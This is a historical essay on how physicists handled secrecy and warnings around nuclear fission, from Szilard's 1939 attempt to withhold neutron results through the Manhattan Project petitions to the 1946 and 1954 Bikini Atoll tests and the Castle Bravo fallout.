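Szilard had no job and no radium for his neutron source. He borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew, rented a gram of radium, and got permission to work at Columbia for three months. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn took one afternoon to detect the neutrons they were looking for. Fermi borrowed the source and found them with a different experiment.

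The Columbia groups measured about two neutrons emitted for each one the uranium absorbed, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history. At that rate, a chain reaction would keep going only if uranium absorbed more than half of the new neutrons. Such a reaction was barely possible, but Szilard later recalled thinking that night that the world was "headed for grief".

German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March. The next day, the Columbia physicists sent their results to *Physical Review*. A few days later Szilard, Fermi and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, met in Washington to decide whether to let the journal print them. Szilard and Teller opposed publication. Fermi thought publishing was a basic duty of science, but after a long argument he said that this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority. He arranged for the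 journal to hold the papers.

Before they left Washington, they learned that *Nature* had printed a paper from Joliot-Curie, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski showing that fission released neutrons. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that the French had not yet published the number of neutrons, the crucial figure. He argued that if Columbia withheld its results, Joliot-Curie would have to do the same, because otherwise Columbia could read his results while he could not read Columbia's. The plan's weakness was that Joliot-Curie would also get all the credit. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, who took several weeks to decide.

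Szilard's friends kept recruiting other physicists. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled Halban, whom he knew well, with a detailed plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt proved who had been first, but the journals would delay printing. Manuscripts would circulate privately among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. The plan removed one of the main reasons for publishing anyway, the fear of losing credit for a discovery.

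Most people they approached agreed. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr, the leading physicist in Denmark, doubted both that fission could make a devastating explosion and that anyone could keep it secret, but he went along. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington that had published on neutrons from uranium also agreed. John Tate, who edited *Physical Review* and handled nearly all important American physics papers, knew of the plan and could put other authors in touch with the organisers.

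### Why Paris published

The French team discussed Weisskopf's cable at length. Weart reconstructed their reasons from the cables, Joliot-Curie's papers and later interviews:

- Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy in principle.
- The team could hardly believe that everybody would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia.
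- If somebody else published first, they might have trouble raising money for nuclear power, which they thought much closer than a bomb.
- Copies sent privately around four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

They were right about the bomb design that physicists then had in mind, which needed tons of natural uranium. Nobody had yet discovered plutonium or seriously considered separating out enough uranium-235 for a bomb.

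A news agency's mistake also annoyed Joliot-Curie's team. Science Service had reported in February that the Carnegie group had seen neutrons from uranium. Those were delayed neutrons, which the fragments gave off seconds after fission, and they were too few to sustain a chain reaction. But in March the agency described the French discovery as a confirmation of the American one. Around 5 April the team cabled that the secrecy proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press already had the story.

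In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account from 1945, Smyth blamed the French refusal to delay publication on a similar slip, a letter sent to *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. That can't have been the whole reason. Szilard replied that the Carnegie result was harmless and that the group had promised to cooperate, and he asked again whether the French would delay their papers. The French answered the same day, saying they would publish now.

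Pegram then gave up on secrecy as well, and the Columbia papers went to press. According to Szilard, this was partly because of a misunderstanding. Rabi had visited Illinois, found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew about Columbia's results, and concluded that the news had leaked. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, after Goldhaber had promised to keep quiet.

### What the Paris papers set off

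On 22 April *Nature* printed a second French paper, which estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The modern figure is about 2.5. A chain reaction needs 40% of the neutrons to cause another fission if each fission releases 2.5, but only 29% if each releases 3.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it is.

In Britain, George Thomson warned the government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry after a colleague's talk on fission, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. By the end of April, German officials had held a secret meeting and started a project. The French results may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences.

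Weart concludes that the French paper precipitated the official programmes in Britain and Germany, and the timing supports him. It is harder to say how long silence would have delayed them. Physicists everywhere had known about fission since January, and many had already thought of chain reactions. But Weart found that only Paris and Columbia were then doing experiments of this kind. If both had kept quiet, officials might have gone some months without a number to act on.

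### The withheld papers of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. President Roosevelt had set up a uranium committee after receiving a letter from Albert Einstein that Szilard helped to write, and Szilard hoped the committee would impose secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists for papers they withheld, since they had not yet made their names. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

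Szilard had already asked *Physical Review*, in February 1940, to hold his own long paper arguing that a reactor would probably work. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a thesis that was in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the result secret. But Pegram had changed his mind since 1939, and he asked Fermi not to publish it.

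In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn common uranium into a new element that would also split. Turner had not realised that this element, plutonium, offered the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard's reply exaggerated by implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, and Turner agreed to delay publication.

Then, on 15 June, *Physical Review* published a report by two Berkeley physicists on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. The two had not seen its connection with bombs. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

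By then, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was setting up a system to review fission papers before publication. He had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard and Wigner, and he sat on a division of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. Around the beginning of June, he got the division to approve a committee on publications, and he took charge of its work on uranium. He wrote to journal editors asking them to send him any fission papers they received. His committee cleared the harmless ones for printing and circulated the others to a small number of researchers, promising to publish them eventually with their original dates.

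Within weeks Breit's committee controlled American publication on fission, with no government involvement. The controls kept some important results out of print. According to a review in Inference of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley submitted two letters on the discovery of plutonium, and the details weren't published until after the war. Wellerstein told Grace that this system gradually grew into the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project, and that its founders had expected it to be temporary.

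### Did secrecy slow Germany down?

The best-known claim for Szilard's campaign concerns Fermi's measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A natural-uranium reactor needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons are more likely to cause fission. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg tested German graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. Germany then relied on heavy water from Norway, and Allied attacks repeatedly interrupted the supply. Weart suggested that the war might conceivably have gone differently if Fermi had published his result.

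Bothe measured how far neutrons spread through the graphite. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor programmes, gives his result as about 35 centimetres, against a correct value of about 50. Absorption varies with the inverse square of this distance, so his graphite seemed to absorb about twice as many neutrons as it should have, since (50/35)² ≈ 2.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that the graphite itself was the main reason Bothe measured such high neutron absorption. It contained about seven parts per million of boron, and one boron atom absorbs slow neutrons about as readily as 240,000 carbon atoms. Bothe had tried to allow for impurities by burning some graphite and testing the ash, but the boron escaped in the smoke through a process that chemists didn't understand until the 1950s. Bothe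 and Fermi also used a value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons that was about a fifth too low. When Park and colleagues corrected for this, absorption in the German graphite came to 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the best American graphite and 3.2 for pure carbon.

The Americans succeeded largely because they had purer petroleum coke for making graphite. According to EPJ's 2025 summary of this research, *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*, Fermi's tests in January 1941 were as discouraging as Bothe's, and the decisive low-boron coke turned up in Pennsylvania later that year.

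Fermi's figure might still have helped the Germans by showing that the problem was impurities, not the carbon itself. But Wilhelm Hanle found the boron in German graphite within months of Bothe's test, and German industry had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940. According to Ord, Soviet physicists published on graphite's merits as a moderator in *Physical Review* in 1940, and no country that needed the information seems to have noticed. The evidence that secrecy had a large effect is therefore weak. Withholding the figure may also have hurt the Allies, since the British regarded carbon as an unlikely moderator until the Americans corrected them.

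Holding back Turner's paper probably gained little time either. According to Ord, the Germans had worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb by July 1940, two months after Turner. The secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that prominent Americans no longer appeared in the journals and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

According to MIRI's summary, Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average over the ways events could have gone. For example, if publishing a paper had a 10% chance of saving the Germans a year and otherwise made no difference, withholding it would delay them by about five weeks on average. Grace added that the delay may not have mattered much, because the German project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. Her conclusion seems about right given what Szilard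 could have known in 1940. He could not tell which paper would matter, and withholding one did fairly little harm.

### One refusal

If ten laboratories can make a dangerous measurement and each independently has a 90% chance of staying silent, the chance that all ten stay silent is only about 35%. Raising that to 90% would require each laboratory to have about a 99% chance of staying silent.

The problem looked even worse from Paris. If Joliot-Curie thought that each of the other nine laboratories was 90% likely to keep quiet, he would put the chance of all nine doing so at only 39%. If any of them published, his silence would protect nothing, and he would lose the credit and perhaps his funding. A physicist who doubted the agreement therefore had a good reason to break it, and the others could work this out. The laboratories' decisions also depended on one another. Fermi had been ready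 to keep quiet for as long as there was a secret to keep, and Pegram gave in once the French had refused.

Weart thinks the French might have found the scheme more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Bohr was willing to help, but he apparently did not immediately send even the letter he had drafted to his own institute. Fermi, who had agreed to abide by a vote, was an unlikely advocate.

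By June 1940 the Americans no longer needed Joliot-Curie's consent. The war had already silenced the French, British and German laboratories, and Breit could write to editors with the National Academy's backing. The war had also changed minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now practically at war. This partly fits the shared-signal account, since the fall of France was a public event that revealed nothing new about uranium. But it also gave physicists a much stronger practical reason for secrecy, so embarrassment need not have played any part in their change of mind. The preparation account fits better, because Szilard had been refining the plan since 1935 and Breit had an institution that could carry it out.

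Breit's other important change was to involve the journals. Suppose again that each of ten laboratories has a 10% chance of submitting a dangerous paper, but that editors now stop 95% of such papers. Each laboratory's chance of publishing one falls to 0.5%, and the chance that none is published rises from 35% to 0.995¹⁰, or 95%. The 1939 plan had included journals too, but only to help authors who had already agreed to wait. Joliot-Curie sent both of his papers to *Nature*, whose help Blackett and Cockcroft were expecting. If its editors had already committed to the plan, they could have held the second paper, though he might then have sent it to a French journal.

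## Warnings inside the atomic bomb project, 1939–1945

By the summer of 1939 the attempt to keep fission research secret had failed, and Szilard turned to the American government. Over the next six years, he and other scientists warned officials that a bomb was possible, asked whether it might ignite the atmosphere, and argued that using it on Japan without warning would start an arms race.

### The Einstein letter

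Szilard wanted about 50 tons of graphite and 5 tons of uranium, costing around $35,000, to test whether a chain reaction would run. Columbia was reluctant to pay, and the Army and Navy refused. According to OSTI, Szilard and Wigner drove to Albert Einstein's summer house on Long Island on 16 July to ask for help, and over the next two weeks Szilard helped Einstein draft a letter to President Roosevelt. In it, Einstein warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs, perhaps too heavy to carry by air, and that Germany might be working on them.

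Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, delivered the letter on 11 October. Ten days later a new Advisory Committee on Uranium first met, with Szilard, Wigner and Teller present. Lyman Briggs, who ran the government's standards laboratory, chaired the committee, and its first grant was $6,000.

The 1939 warning reached the head of state more directly, and got a quicker reply, than most scientific warnings do, but little followed at first. Ord estimates that the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb up to September 1942 and about $1.8 billion over the next three years. According to MIRI, Grace concluded that the 1939 committee does not appear to have caused that later acceleration.

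### The British estimate

Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists working in Birmingham, England, tried to calculate the *critical mass* of a bomb, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Frisch had earlier helped to explain fission. The year before, the French physicist Francis Perrin had published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons if a surrounding material reflected neutrons back into the uranium. Frisch and Peierls instead considered nearly pure uranium-235. They also considered the fast neutrons that come straight from fission, because a bomb that relied on slow neutrons would blow itself apart before much of the uranium had split.

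Frisch and Peierls calculated a figure of about 600 grams. The modern figure is about 46 kilograms, and their estimate was too low because they overestimated how readily uranium-235 splits, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025). Their main conclusion still held, because 46 kilograms is about a thousandth of Perrin's figure and an aircraft could carry it.

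In their memorandum to the British government, they also argued that no shelter would protect people on a large scale, so the best defence against a German bomb was the threat of a similar one. Oliphant, who worked at the same university, forwarded the memorandum to Henry Tizard, who headed an official committee on science and air warfare. The government then set up a group of physicists under the code name MAUD to examine the idea.

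The MAUD committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, and that a plant costing $20 million could make ten bombs a year. Ord calculates that the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much, and that each bomb cost about 70 times the committee's estimate.

In Washington, Briggs filed the report and did not show it to his scientists. Oliphant flew over that summer to find out why nobody had responded. He told Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and both men pressed for action. On 9 October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, Roosevelt approved a much larger effort.

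The MAUD report achieved more than Einstein's letter partly because it told officials how much a bomb would weigh and cost and when it might be ready, so they could compare it with other weapons. The letter told them only that a bomb might be possible. The MAUD Committee had also spent over a year on the problem, and American physicists could check its arithmetic. Einstein had done no research on fission, and he was asking for money for his friends' experiments. The report also contained physics that the Americans had missed. By Ord's account, they had not considered a fast-neutron uranium bomb until the British told them about it.

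Two more years of war had also made officials readier to listen, which complicates the comparison. The figures had no effect while they sat in Briggs's files, and Oliphant's visit and Lawrence's reputation probably mattered as much as the estimate. Britain had moved faster partly because Tizard's committee already existed to consider such ideas, as the preparation account predicts.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

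In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Teller, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and five others. Among other subjects, they discussed a bomb that would use fission to start *fusion*, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only when they are hot enough to collide at very high speed.

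Teller noticed that such heat might also fuse the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the sea. If the fusing air produced energy faster than it lost it, it would heat the air next to it, and the reaction would spread around the world. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take any chance of such a reaction.

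The group immediately did further calculations, which convinced Teller and the others that the danger had appeared only because of his very pessimistic assumptions.

The fullest surviving version of the argument is a secret report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946. They compared how fast hot air gains energy from reactions between nitrogen nuclei with how fast it loses energy, mainly through radiation that electrons give off as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to that radiation, so the energy escapes. A fire could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses at some temperature.

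Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so the three assumed that any two that touched would react. Even then, the energy lost always exceeded the energy the reactions released. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, about 1.6 to 1, at a little over 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of a fission bomb. Heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In a fireball that large, escaping radiation would also collide with hot electrons and carry off still more energy.

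They were less firm at the end of the report, where they wrote that the air might burn in some more complicated way and that further work was highly desirable. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory ruled out the danger for both air and sea. They calculated that igniting the oceans would require a 20-million-megaton bomb and about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

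Writers disagree about when physicists became confident that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Jason Matheny, as director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote that the calculations came only after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. He also mentioned an account in which Fermi put the chance of disaster as high as 10%. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* states that physicists knew before the test that the disaster could not happen.

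The 1946 date of the surviving report probably explains much of the confusion. The Berkeley group did its calculations in 1942, and Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier, still unpublished report in 1943. Most of the physicists involved were therefore probably confident before Trinity, though it is hard to judge how good their reasons were.

Some unease remained about the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from what they knew. He was arguing that a fusion bomb would be no more dangerous in this respect, so he had a reason to exaggerate the contrast. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Fermi jokingly took bets before the test on whether it would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, was annoyed at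 first but later decided that the joke had calmed people's nerves. James Conant, a senior science administrator, briefly thought that the atmosphere had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he had expected.

In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. When he asked Bethe in 2000, Bethe replied that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large.

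The figure is still a clue to what Compton thought acceptable, since he seems never to have corrected Buck. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, even without counting future generations. Kent argues that to be consistent with ordinary radiation safety rules, the risk would have to be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, roughly three billion times smaller than Compton's limit.

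Ord credits the physicists for checking whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but he criticizes how they did it. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb to work. He suggests that a second team could have repeated the analysis independently, while others looked for the strongest case against going ahead. His worry about mistakes is reasonable, because in 1954 Los Alamos scientists badly underestimated the yield of a fusion bomb. But the argument against ignition had a wide margin at the temperatures a real bomb could reach, so it could tolerate a larger error than a yield prediction could.

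The Berkeley group took Teller's worry seriously on the basis of a calculation alone, without a fire alarm. This is weak evidence against the shared-signal account, because the group only had to do more physics, and nobody had to stop work or defy a superior.

Daniel Ellsberg, a former planner of American nuclear strategy, has written that there is no evidence the scientists ever took the question to civilian leaders. In Germany, the question seems to have reached Hitler. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not promise that a fission reaction could be controlled with certainty, and that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the earth into "a glowing star".

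### The race with Germany

In June 1942, a month before the Berkeley meeting, German leaders decided against a full-scale bomb project. They expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the labour and materials elsewhere. Belfield, in *Are you really in a race?* (2022), argues that the Allies were therefore racing a country that had already dropped out, and that their scientists may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade.

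The spending figures support the first part of his argument. Groves took charge in September 1942, and by Ord's figures more than 99% of American spending came after that. The "decade" is much more speculative, since nobody knows what the United States or the Soviet Union would have spent on a bomb in peacetime.

It was still reasonable to fear a German bomb in 1940. Frisch later explained that Britain was at war and the idea of a bomb was fairly obvious, so some German scientists had probably had it too. Germany could also have afforded to try to build one, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb.

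The Allies did little to find out, which is harder to excuse. Ord is surprised that they hardly spied on the German project until after the Normandy landings in 1944. After the first American reactor ran in December 1942, some physicists feared that Germany had been running reactors for years and might use the radioactive products to poison food. By mid-1943 they were working out which substances the Allies could best use as poison themselves. They stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try it.

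Belfield calls the Einstein letter a tragedy, and Einstein said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. If Grace is right about the 1939 committee, Belfield and Einstein both gave the letter too much weight. The MAUD report, written in Britain while German aircraft were bombing the country, did more than the letter to speed up the American project. The decision to continue the project after the Allies learned that Germany had failed deserves more criticism than the letter does.

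Towards the end of 1944, it became clear at Los Alamos that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come with the British team, decided he no longer had a reason to be there and asked to leave. He seems to have been the only scientist to resign on those grounds. Rotblat later wrote that the most common reason colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity, while others wanted to wait until the war with Japan was over and some feared for their careers.

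### The warnings of 1945

Szilard had not always opposed using the bomb. In January 1944 he urged Vannevar Bush, who had directed the uranium research before the Army took over, to speed up the work. He argued that unless somebody used atomic weapons in the war, the public would not grasp their power and would not accept the sacrifices that peace required.

By March 1945 Szilard was more worried about what would follow the bomb, and he wrote a memorandum arguing that American cities would be vulnerable to atomic attack and that the country needed international control of the weapons. Einstein again wrote to Roosevelt on his behalf, but the president died on 12 April before Szilard could meet him. An aide to President Truman sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. Byrnes refused to pass the memorandum on. Szilard recalled him saying that Congress would want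 to know what it had got for the two billion dollars spent on the bomb.

Other scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory were having similar discussions, which according to CERN Courier were mainly about whether to bomb a Japanese city and how inspectors could verify an agreement to control nuclear materials. On 11 June James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, signed what became known as the Franck Report, along with Szilard and five colleagues. In OSTI's summary, they argued that attacking Japan before demonstrating the bomb somewhere uninhabited would make an arms race certain, and that only international control could then stop it.

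A scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton already advised the government on such questions. The panel considered various demonstrations of the bomb, any of which might have failed or left Japan's leaders unmoved, and reported that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

In July Compton had the Chicago laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, poll 150 of its scientists on what to do with the bomb. They answered as follows:

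- 15% chose to use it in whatever way was most effective militarily.
- 46% chose a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender before full use.
- 26% chose a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, also followed by a new chance to surrender.
- 11% chose a public demonstration but no military use.
- 2% chose to keep the bomb secret and not use it in the war.

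The most popular answer, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest. It could mean an explosion over empty land or an attack on a military base in a city. Depending on how the scientists understood it, between 15% and 61% of them were willing to start with an attack. Only 13% ruled out military use altogether.

Szilard was also circulating a petition to Truman. His first draft opposed any use of the bomb, but he softened it to attract more signatures. The final version, dated 17 July, said that the United States should not attack Japan with atomic bombs unless it had published detailed peace terms and Japan had refused to surrender. Szilard and 69 others signed it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) puts the total number of signatures across all the drafts at between 65 and 150.

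Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, and Nichols passed it to Groves. Groves kept it until August, when he sent it to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Stimson was away, and his assistant filed it as secret. Truman never saw it. The order to use the bomb had already gone out on 25 July. Ord says Byrnes blocked the petition, probably confusing it with the memorandum Byrnes turned down in the spring.

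### What the scientists knew of one another's doubts

In 1941 Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small political committee, and Bush told the scientists not to discuss policy or suggest ideas. Groves later divided the work so that each person knew only what their job required. Many people on the project did not know they were making a bomb, so they could not have formed a view about using it.

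At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, the petition spread quickly until the military stopped it, saying it was a security risk because it implied that the project had a usable bomb. The petition did imply this, so scientists could not openly collect signatures against using the bomb without revealing that it existed. Rotblat had left Los Alamos on the understanding that he would not tell his colleagues why.

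Teller agreed to take the petition to Los Alamos but did not circulate it. He later said he was ashamed of having let Oppenheimer persuade him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. In early July 1945, however, he gave a different reason, arguing that using the bomb in the war might help people see how terrible it was. Szilard had made much the same argument the year before. Teller may not have been hiding any doubts in 1945.

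It is hard to say whether the project suffered from pluralistic ignorance. The Chicago poll shows what scientists at one laboratory privately thought, but nobody asked them what they believed their colleagues thought, and nobody ran such a poll at Los Alamos. Lilli Hornig, a chemist there, heard about the petition and thought it was a good idea, but she felt that the military had decided long before to use the bomb. She might have learned from the Chicago poll that many others shared her doubts, but she would still have had no reason to think the military would listen.

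## The bomb tests at Bikini Atoll, 1946 and 1954

Between 1946 and 1958, the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in and around the Marshall Islands in the central Pacific. Reporters and film crews watched the first two at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, and many people were less afraid of the bomb afterward. On 1 March 1954, a secret test at the same atoll dropped radioactive dust on inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and alarm about testing spread around the world.

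### Operation Crossroads

The Navy wanted to know whether its ships could survive an atomic bomb. It chose Bikini for the 1946 tests, called Operation Crossroads, because the atoll was remote, had a sheltered lagoon and lay within range of a bomber base. The 162 people who lived there owned the land.

*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, reports that the Navy asked the Bikinians for their atoll and thought it had treated them considerately. But under Marshallese custom, they could not refuse such a request. In March 1946 the Bikinians moved to Rongerik, an uninhabited atoll that could not feed them. A fire destroyed most of its coconut trees the next year, and by early 1948 they were starving. The Navy moved them to tents beside a runway on Kwajalein, and eight months later to Kili, a small island without a lagoon.

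Before the tests, some people feared that the bombs would blow a hole in the sea floor or turn the oceans to gas. Admiral William Blandy, who commanded the operation, publicly promised that they would do neither.

More than 70 target ships were anchored in the lagoon, some carrying goats, pigs and rats in place of crews. On 1 July a bomber dropped the first bomb, Able, which missed its target by about 1,500 feet and exploded in the air. It sank five ships. Many of the reporters, watching from miles away, were disappointed. The second bomb, Baker, exploded underwater on 25 July. It threw up a column of water that dwarfed the nearby battleships, and it sank several more ships, including an aircraft carrier.

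Most of the fleet was still afloat, and people who had heard that one bomb could destroy a city took this as good news. William Laurence of the *New York Times*, who had watched the bombing of Nagasaki from the air, wrote that the public's awe of the bomb had given way to a relief that the facts did not justify. He may have overstated the change, because in national surveys both before and after the tests, most Americans said that the bomb did not worry them much.

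### The contamination after Baker

The number of sunken ships reflected only the force of the blast. When Baker's column of water fell back, it spread a radioactive mist over much of the fleet. The military's evaluation board later compared the contaminated ships to radioactive stoves and said the radiation would have killed their crews without causing pain at first.

The Navy had no workable plan for cleaning the ships. Sailors hosed and scrubbed the decks, but the radioactivity stayed in the paint, rust and wood. Stafford Warren, the doctor in charge of radiological safety, warned that the men were in danger and complained that ships' officers resented his rules. The officers could see nothing wrong with the ships, and the monitors' Geiger counters could not detect plutonium. In August Warren showed Blandy an image of a lagoon fish, made on photographic film by the fish's own radioactivity,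 and Blandy stopped the cleaning at Bikini. The Navy eventually sank most of the surviving target ships.

The government also cancelled the planned third shot, a deep underwater test. Kunkle and Ristvet suggest that Baker had "perhaps overawed" the planners, but there were other reasons to cancel. As late as spring 1947 the United States had material for only 13 bombs, and the weapons designers at Los Alamos had little interest in what they called "those Navy tests". The safety staff's warnings probably contributed to the decision, but it is hard to say how much.

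Crossroads worked almost like a fire alarm in reverse. Millions of people saw the same pictures of ships still afloat and knew that others had seen them too, which made it easier to treat the bomb as just a bigger weapon. Cameras could not show the contamination in the same way. David Bradley, a doctor on Warren's staff, described it in a bestseller, *No Place to Hide*, but the book did not appear until 1948, two years after the tests.

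### The missing fallout of 1952

For Crossroads, the Navy had temporarily moved the people of Eniwetok, Rongelap and Wotho, because nobody knew where the radioactive debris would travel. Planners were still cautious in November 1952. Before they tested Mike, a hydrogen bomb, at Eniwetok, they took the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, to safety on a ship. Mike released 10.4 megatons, the energy of 10.4 million tons of TNT and about 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

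Before the Mike test, scientists also met in Chicago to discuss whether the explosion might cause an undersea landslide and a tsunami, and an Air Force officer and an astronomer studied whether its dust might cool the Earth. They judged both risks small, and neither disaster happened.

Surveyors found no fallout at Ujelang and could account for only about 5% of Mike's debris. The usual explanation was that the rest had risen into the calm air of the stratosphere, where it would stay until it was no longer dangerous. It could also have fallen into the open sea, where hardly anyone was measuring.

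Planners of the next series, Operation Castle, thought that earlier fears of fallout looked unrealistic after Mike. They also had tighter budgets and wanted to avoid evacuating islanders. In *It's The 70th Anniversary Of The Castle Bravo Nuclear Test*, Pierce (2024) quotes Merril Eisenbud, who ran the health and safety laboratory of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, recalling that an influential group insisted Mike had produced no fallout at all. The AEC recommended keeping ships or aircraft ready for an evacuation, but the military refused.

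### Bravo and lithium-7

Mike weighed 80,000 pounds and needed refrigeration, so no aircraft could have delivered it as a weapon. The first Castle test, Bravo, used a solid compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as fuel. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15.

The usual explanation concerns the two kinds of lithium in the fuel. About 40% was lithium-6, which splits when a neutron hits it and produces *tritium*, a still heavier form of hydrogen:

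lithium-6 + neutron → helium + tritium

In the heat of the explosion, the tritium fuses with deuterium:

tritium + deuterium → helium + fast neutron

This releases most of the fusion energy, and the new neutron can go on to split more lithium. The other 60% of the lithium was lithium-7. The designers assumed that it would be inert, because a lithium-7 nucleus that absorbed a neutron would take about a second to decay, long after the explosion was over. But a fast enough neutron does not have to be absorbed. It can break the nucleus apart:

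lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium + tritium + slower neutron

This reaction uses up about 2.5 million electronvolts of energy. Neutrons from fusion carry about 14 million, so they can easily supply it. The tritium it makes releases 17.6 million when it fuses, and the neutron, now slower, can still split lithium-6. More than half of the lithium was therefore fuel the designers had not counted. The extra fusion also produced more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium in the bomb.

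Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos scientist who worked on Castle, later said that the laboratory had missed a reaction in lithium-7 entirely. But according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents, the government was still keeping secret exactly how the scientists had miscalculated.

The historian Alex Wellerstein describes Bravo's scientists as setting off "a weapon whose size they did not know". He is right about their best estimate, but the task force's scientists had also asked Los Alamos how large the yield could be. The answer, which arrived on 18 February, allowed for as much as 15 megatons. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had privately assumed an even higher limit when he decided how far away aircraft should stay, and Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved the aircrews.

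The 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere assumed the worst about an unmeasured reaction, whereas the best estimate of Bravo's yield assumed that lithium-7 would not react at all. Care with the other reactions could not correct that error. The request for a maximum yield was closer to the 1946 method, and it worked. The islanders were harmed mainly because the fallout forecast was wrong.

### The decision to fire

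Bravo was to explode on a reef, where it would throw up a huge amount of crushed coral. Forecasters expected the dangerous dust to come from a column about 15 miles wide, and assumed that any dust above the column would stay in the stratosphere or come down too late to matter. They counted only the first 12 hours of fallout, the time dust would take to reach the ground from the base of the stratosphere, about 60,000 feet up, at the usual rate of 5,000 feet an hour.

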